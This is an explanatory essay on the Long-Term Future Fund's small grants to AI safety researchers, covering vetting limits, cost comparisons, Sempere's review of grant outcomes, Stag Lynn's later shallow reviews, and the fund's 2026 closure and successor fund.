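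Funders could offer three years of support instead of one. This would give researchers time to learn and then use what they learned, but it would also triple the cost of choosing the wrong person. A compromise is to promise further money if an outside researcher finds the first year's work good enough.

### The limits of vetting

Longer grants would require better vetting, which the LTFF already found difficult. Habryka said properly assessing the strangers who applied in April would have taken another 250 to 500 hours. That would have occupied two or three of the five managers full-time for the month of the review.

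One reader replied that two people working full-time for a month was a reasonable amount of work for distributing nearly $1 million, and the cost estimates support this. Another commenter calculated from Habryka's estimate of CEA's costs that staff time cost about $85 an hour. At that rate, 500 hours would cost $42,500, less than 5% of the money the managers recommended. A third reader proposed spending a similar share of the money on permanent staff, who could handle questions and collect missing information.

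Habryka was open to hiring help, but he thought that few people had a record of good judgement about grants and that nearly all of them had other full-time jobs. If he was right, spending more on vetting would have saved the managers some time but would not have given the fund many more people able to make the final decisions.

Readers also suggested judging proposals without knowing who wrote them. This would limit favouritism, but it would also remove the main evidence for people like Lynn, whose plan was a much weaker reason to fund him than Zhu and Habryka's high opinion of him.

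Habryka preferred evidence from working with people. He thought he learned more from spending a few hours on a problem with someone than from an interview, where applicants try to look as good as possible. One applicant had a recommendation from the economist Tyler Cowen, whom Habryka barely knew but whose public work he respected. The recommendation counted in the applicant's favour, but Habryka gave it less weight because he didn't know how freely Cowen recommended people.

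The fund had tried to limit the advantage this gave to well-connected applicants by choosing managers who had different social networks and lived in places as far apart as Australia, Hong Kong and the United States. That gave more people a connection to the committee but didn't help applicants who had no connections.

*How to turn money into AI safety?* considers much stronger vetting, in which a funder would talk to an applicant every day for a week, spend days studying the proposal and check progress weekly. A funder that did this would start to resemble a research organisation. The essay suggests that accepting lower standards for small grants may be more cost-effective, just as an investor can hold many risky shares if they are unlikely to fail together. This reasoning holds if a bad grant only wastes money, but it is much weaker if Habryka was right that poorly checked grants do net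 harm on average.

### Organisations, PhDs and mentored programmes

Some people in AI safety regard independent research as a stopgap while the field has too few organisations. In 2023 the founder of one new organisation guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable applicants as places. He wanted funders to pay small teams to work together for a year, since many people who would join a team would never work alone.

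The options differ widely in cost. The Long-Term Future Fund later published descriptions of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, but changed details to protect the applicants. Its figures are therefore only a rough guide, and they are several years newer than the amounts for Lynn and the EA Hotel.

| Arrangement | Approximate cost per person per year |
|---|---|
| Room at the EA Hotel, 2019 | $7,500 |
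| Stag Lynn's grant, 2019 | $23,000 |
| Three years of PhD work, $175,000 in total | $58,000 |
| Three people building an AI test for three months each, $65,000 in total | $87,000 |
| Six months of independent research, $60,000 in total | $120,000 |
| New research team, as proposed in 2023 | $100,000–$300,000 |

Lynn's grant looks very cheap here, but he was a beginner, while the later independent researcher had already published. The amount for a new team also includes computing, office space and equipment. A $60,000 grant for six months of independent research would need to raise the chance of a success worth $1 million by 6 percentage points to cover its cost, compared with 2.3 points for Lynn's full-year grant.

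New organisations offer researchers colleagues and steadier jobs, but they need people who can lead research. *How to turn money into AI safety?* points out that new staff need experienced colleagues to supervise them, which limits how fast any organisation can grow. Supporters of new organisations answer that people can learn to lead by trying, and that the staff of a failed organisation take their skills elsewhere. Even so, Lynn would get a job at such an organisation only if chosen over applicants with more experience.

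A PhD can offer almost as much freedom as an independent grant. Students usually have funding for three to five years, and a relaxed supervisor may let them work on nearly anything. The supervisor also has a reason to help, because a student's success improves the supervisor's reputation. Sceptics reply that few professors work on the central problems of alignment and that the pressure to publish rewards small, safe results. Either argument could hold, depending on the supervisor.

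Turner's grant combined the two approaches. He was a third-year PhD student who supported himself by teaching, and the LTFF gave him $30,000 so he could spend that time on alignment instead. He kept his university and supervisor, and he had already published ideas that other researchers could judge. Lynn could not have done the same in 2019 because he had not finished his undergraduate degree.

Mentored programmes are a closer alternative for beginners. MATS, one of the best known, pairs people who understand the basics of AI safety with experienced researchers, who guide them through a research project. Mentors see participants work over an extended period, so they can later give funders the kind of evidence that Habryka wanted but rarely had time to collect. However, these programmes turn away many people who could probably contribute.

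The growth of such programmes changed what the LTFF wanted to fund. In 2024 it expected to make fewer grants to people at the very start of their careers, and more to people who already had some training or were moving from successful careers elsewhere. More than two thirds of a typical MATS cohort applied to the fund for money to continue their work.

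## What is known about how the grants turned out

The LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure, according to EA Funds. There is little public evidence of what they achieved. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* seems to be the only review that rates a whole set of them by outcome. Nuño Sempere published it in June 2021, when he was exploring ways to evaluate EA projects.

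### Sempere's review

Sempere looked at the grants of November 2018 and April 2019, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each recipient and judged how far the project had lived up to expectations. He kept the searches short on purpose, hoping to get 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a possible conflict of interest, and rated the other 23:

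| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or exceeded expectations. That figure counts the six grants with very little information as failures. Without them, the share is 11 of 17, or 65%. If all six went well, it is 17 of 23, or 74%. So if Sempere's ratings are right, the true share is between 48% and 74%. Measured by money, the range is wider, from 41% to 76%, because the six unknown grants were larger, averaging about $48,000 against $30,000 for the rest.

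The low end of the range is probably too pessimistic. Sempere at first took a missing online record as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found several recipients had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere described the outcome as "a 30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than any of these figures, and did not show how he got it. One guess is that he counted all 28 grants and treated the five he left out as unsuccessful, which would give 39% by number and 33% by money. He found the rate disappointing, but said it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk for hits-based giving.

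Readers can't check most of the ratings because Sempere published only two examples. He also wrote a version that went through the grants one by one, and some of the fund's managers told him it was at least somewhat useful. He kept it private because a bad review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and a mistaken one could hurt them unfairly.

One was Robert Miles, who had received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. The average audience for his videos rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. He put the cost at about seven cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents counting Miles's other income. But he noted that the value of the videos depends on whether they produce researchers, donors or some wider change, which nobody had measured.

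The other was a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow. Matyuhin reported that the money had kept Kocherga open until 2020, when it became financially independent and moved its events online. Sempere thought the case for its impact looked much as it had three years earlier, and rated the grant as successful as expected.

Both examples show that the ratings measure results against the funder's expectations. An ambitious project that falls short can still be worth more than a modest one that does exactly what its funder expected. The share of grants that met expectations therefore doesn't show whether the money was well spent. Sempere also didn't compare the recipients with applicants the fund rejected in the same rounds, so his ratings don't show what the recipients would have done without the grants.

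Sempere's most useful finding for a grant like Lynn's is that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better, though he gave no figures. He thought this suggested a model in which people first pursue a direction unpaid, show that they can do it, and get money later. He noted that this model has tradeoffs. An obvious one is that it favours people who can afford to work unpaid. This model would also have ruled out most upskilling grants.

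The review has other limits. One person made all the ratings, mostly from public information. The grants covered video production, community building and support for organisations as well as independent research, and Sempere published no separate result for researchers. Only 17 ratings were informative, so even if they were all correct and the grants were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The review also stops at the April 2019 round, four months before Lynn's grant, so it contains no evidence about that grant.

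### Lynn's later public work

Neither Lynn nor the fund seems to have published a report on the funded year. Zhu, who knew the case best, left the fund in early 2020, before the year was over. The fund's September 2020 report, its first after the year ended, includes no new grant to Lynn.

The public work came later, on 27 November 2023, when two LessWrong users, technicalities and Stag, published *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* with a set of appendices. Technicalities is Gavin Leech, who runs the consultancy Arb Research and includes the review among his popular writing in *Research*, his list of publications. The byline doesn't give Stag's surname, so identifying the co-author as Lynn is an inference, but a fairly safe one, since the name is rare and Leech has taught since 2021 at ESPR, one of the summer programmes where Lynn had helped.

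The review lists active research programmes in AI safety. It argues that improving how a field divides its resources requires knowing how it divides them now, and that existing overviews of alignment research were mostly too old. Researchers had no shared record of what everyone was doing, what they had abandoned, or which new ideas were old ones under another name. The post was popular, with a score of about 350 from readers' votes.

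Two successors followed. The LessWrong archive of Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who joined the project, lists Stag as a co-author of both:

- *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), with five authors, appeared on 29 December 2024. Its authors warned that they were not specialists in most of the subjects and had spent only about an hour on each entry. They hoped to help newcomers see their options and to show funders what others had already paid for, though the second aim proved hard.
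- *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), with nine authors, appeared on 17 December 2025. They spent about two hours on each entry and organised some 800 links, after processing a year's worth of papers, forum posts and Twitter. Arb Research ran the project and Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, paid for it.

A new researcher can use these reviews to find out who works on a problem and what the standing objections are, and a funder can use them to look for gaps. But they have the weaknesses of quick surveys. A commenter from AE Studio, one of the groups in the 2025 edition, reported that the titles of three of the group's listed outputs seemed to be made up, probably by a language model, although the links were correct. A critique listed in the same entry did not exist. The authors told another reader that they had written the review themselves and had explained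 how they used language models.

This matches neither of the two projects Zhu had mentioned, certificates of impact and work as a personal assistant, but it is closer to Zhu's broader hope that Lynn would become useful to people working on AI safety. The mismatch doesn't count against the grant, which was meant to leave Lynn free to change plans.

It is unclear whether the grant led to the reviews. The first appeared more than four years after the fund announced the grant, and about three years after the money should have run out. Lynn may have used skills from the funded year, or may have learned what the reviews required in the three years that followed. Lynn may also have met later collaborators through the summer programmes, which Lynn was involved in before the grant. The same invitation might have come if Lynn had finished a degree or taken a job instead. By 2025 another funder was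 paying for the project, so the LTFF could claim only part of the credit even if its grant had been necessary.

Lynn could help settle this by describing what the year involved and which parts proved useful, and Leech could help by explaining why he chose to work with Lynn. Without such evidence, the reviews show that Lynn was still contributing to AI safety years later, which is what the fund wanted, but not that the $23,000 grant was the reason. The lack of earlier public work under Lynn's name would not prove that the year was wasted, either.

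### Grantees who became well known

Supporters of small grants can cite better-known recipients. The fund first supported Alex Turner in April 2019, and he was the first author of a 2023 paper on steering language models by adding a vector to their internal activations while they run. John Wentworth received money in November 2019 to develop a theory of abstraction, and the 2025 shallow review still lists natural abstractions, the line of research he is known for, as active.

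People choose such examples because they turned out well. A fund that made more than 820 grants would probably have a few successes like these even if most of its money achieved nothing. Both men had also published ideas that other researchers took seriously before they received money from the fund, so their cases are better evidence for Sempere's finding about experience than for grants to people who have yet to start.

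The fund's own follow-ups are also selective, because the managers mostly wrote about earlier grantees when giving them more money. In the September 2020 report, Habryka wrote that he had followed Turner's work closely and was happy with its quality. He still had doubts about the approach, but the work had made him more open to it, and several people had told him it had changed their thinking. This follow-up did test Habryka's first judgement, because he had originally expected little from Turner's research direction.

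Joe Collman, another returning grantee, had received $10,000 for independent research on debate, a technique in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth. The managers heard good things about his work, and he had begun to collaborate with Beth Barnes at OpenAI. They gave him another $25,000. Adam Gleave, who had recently joined the fund as a manager, wrote that he nevertheless applied "a fairly high bar" to independent research because he believed most people were more productive in a research organisation. Collman had met that bar by showing that he could make progress alone and find established researchers to work with. Gleave hoped the grant would help Collman produce work to show to employers.

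### Later evaluations

Others later evaluated the fund, but not the results of its grants. In a 2020 survey, EA Funds asked donors how likely they were to recommend the LTFF to a friend or colleague, and their answers averaged 6.5 out of 10. Some donors wanted more grants to established institutions. Others were satisfied but gave low scores because their friends had no interest in the long-term future, so the survey was a poor measure even of donors' opinions.

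The most thorough outside assessment of the LTFF is in Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023). Its researchers spent about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. They recommended the fund to donors because it had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money, and because they knew of no clearly better option for reducing global catastrophic risks. They also wanted the managers to record their reasons better and answer applicants faster, and blamed both problems on a rise in applications that the managers had struggled to keep up with.

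The fund grew considerably, and Bergal and colleagues reported that it paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, after accepting 37% of applications. The 28 grants Sempere evaluated make up about 3% of all the grants the fund made, and nobody seems to have evaluated the later ones in the same way. In 2021 he was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had done such an evaluation before, and he suggested using the reports that grantees already sent to CEA.

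Mentored programmes such as MATS are better placed to follow up, because their participants start together and stay in contact with mentors. But a high share of alumni in AI safety jobs would not by itself show that a programme had worked, because these programmes choose people who already have good prospects. A better test, for both programmes and grants, would compare the people selected with applicants who were narrowly turned down.

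### Why the fund closed

Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF in its last years, announced its closure on 11 August 2026, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh wrote that the managers had decided to step back. He stressed that the reasons were personal and that colleagues might disagree with some of them.

One reason was that the managers had other work that seemed more valuable. Parikh also doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop deep knowledge, since grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. The LTFF had tried to avoid this problem by relying on people who did such work and assessed grants on the side. But small grants take a lot of staff time, and CEA benefits from having people who do nothing else.

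Another reason was legal. Many of the grants that excited Parikh most were legally awkward for CEA, including grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to politics. These grants took up disproportionate time, and Parikh increasingly kept CEA's limits in mind when choosing what to consider. Parikh thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working within it.

Parikh did not claim that grants to individuals had gone badly, and listed them among the kinds of grant that were most exciting but hardest to make. However, the announcement does weaken one argument for these grants. When the LTFF began, few others funded AI safety, but by 2026 several funders had large programmes for technical research and for people changing careers. Someone in Lynn's position would then have had more places to apply, so a grant from any one of them would be less likely to determine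 whether that person could do the work.

The fund had about $3.7 million left. The managers decided to spend about $2.8 million on existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope, mostly through a new platform Habryka had started, and to give about $0.9 million to a successor fund at EA Funds.

On Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank projects and funders choose whose rankings to follow. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. For example, two funders giving $3 million and $1 million would pay $30,000 and $10,000 towards a $40,000 project. The platform normally charges a 5% fee, but waived it for the LTFF to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter on the announcement replied that the bigger problem was that, in such a small field, many recipients would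 be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

### The Transformative AI Fund

Lowe Lundin runs the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, full-time. Parikh chose not to pass on the LTFF's name, arguing that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and that a new team should earn its own reputation. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) likewise says that its researchers won't rely on their assessment of the LTFF when they judge the new fund.

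The fund accepts applications from individuals as well as organisations and typically grants between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. In the announcement, Lundin promises fast decisions and tolerance of failure, and warns donors that most grants will return little or nothing. Lundin also assumes, as Zhu had about Lynn, that people who can't get money in time may settle for a PhD or a secure job that does less good.

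But the new fund has different priorities. EA Funds expects donations from people who became rich through AI to grow enormously, and argues that the field has too few organisations to use the money well. It thinks there are already many ways to develop people, including upskilling grants, but much less support for anyone starting an organisation. Someone with Lynn's plan could still apply, but the fund does not consider upskilling grants scarce.

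EA Funds has promised to start publishing quarterly reports before the end of 2026, with figures on the types, sizes and assessed impact of its grants. The totals will include grants that need to stay private. Giving What We Can plans to evaluate the fund in early 2027, when few of the grants will be old enough to show results.
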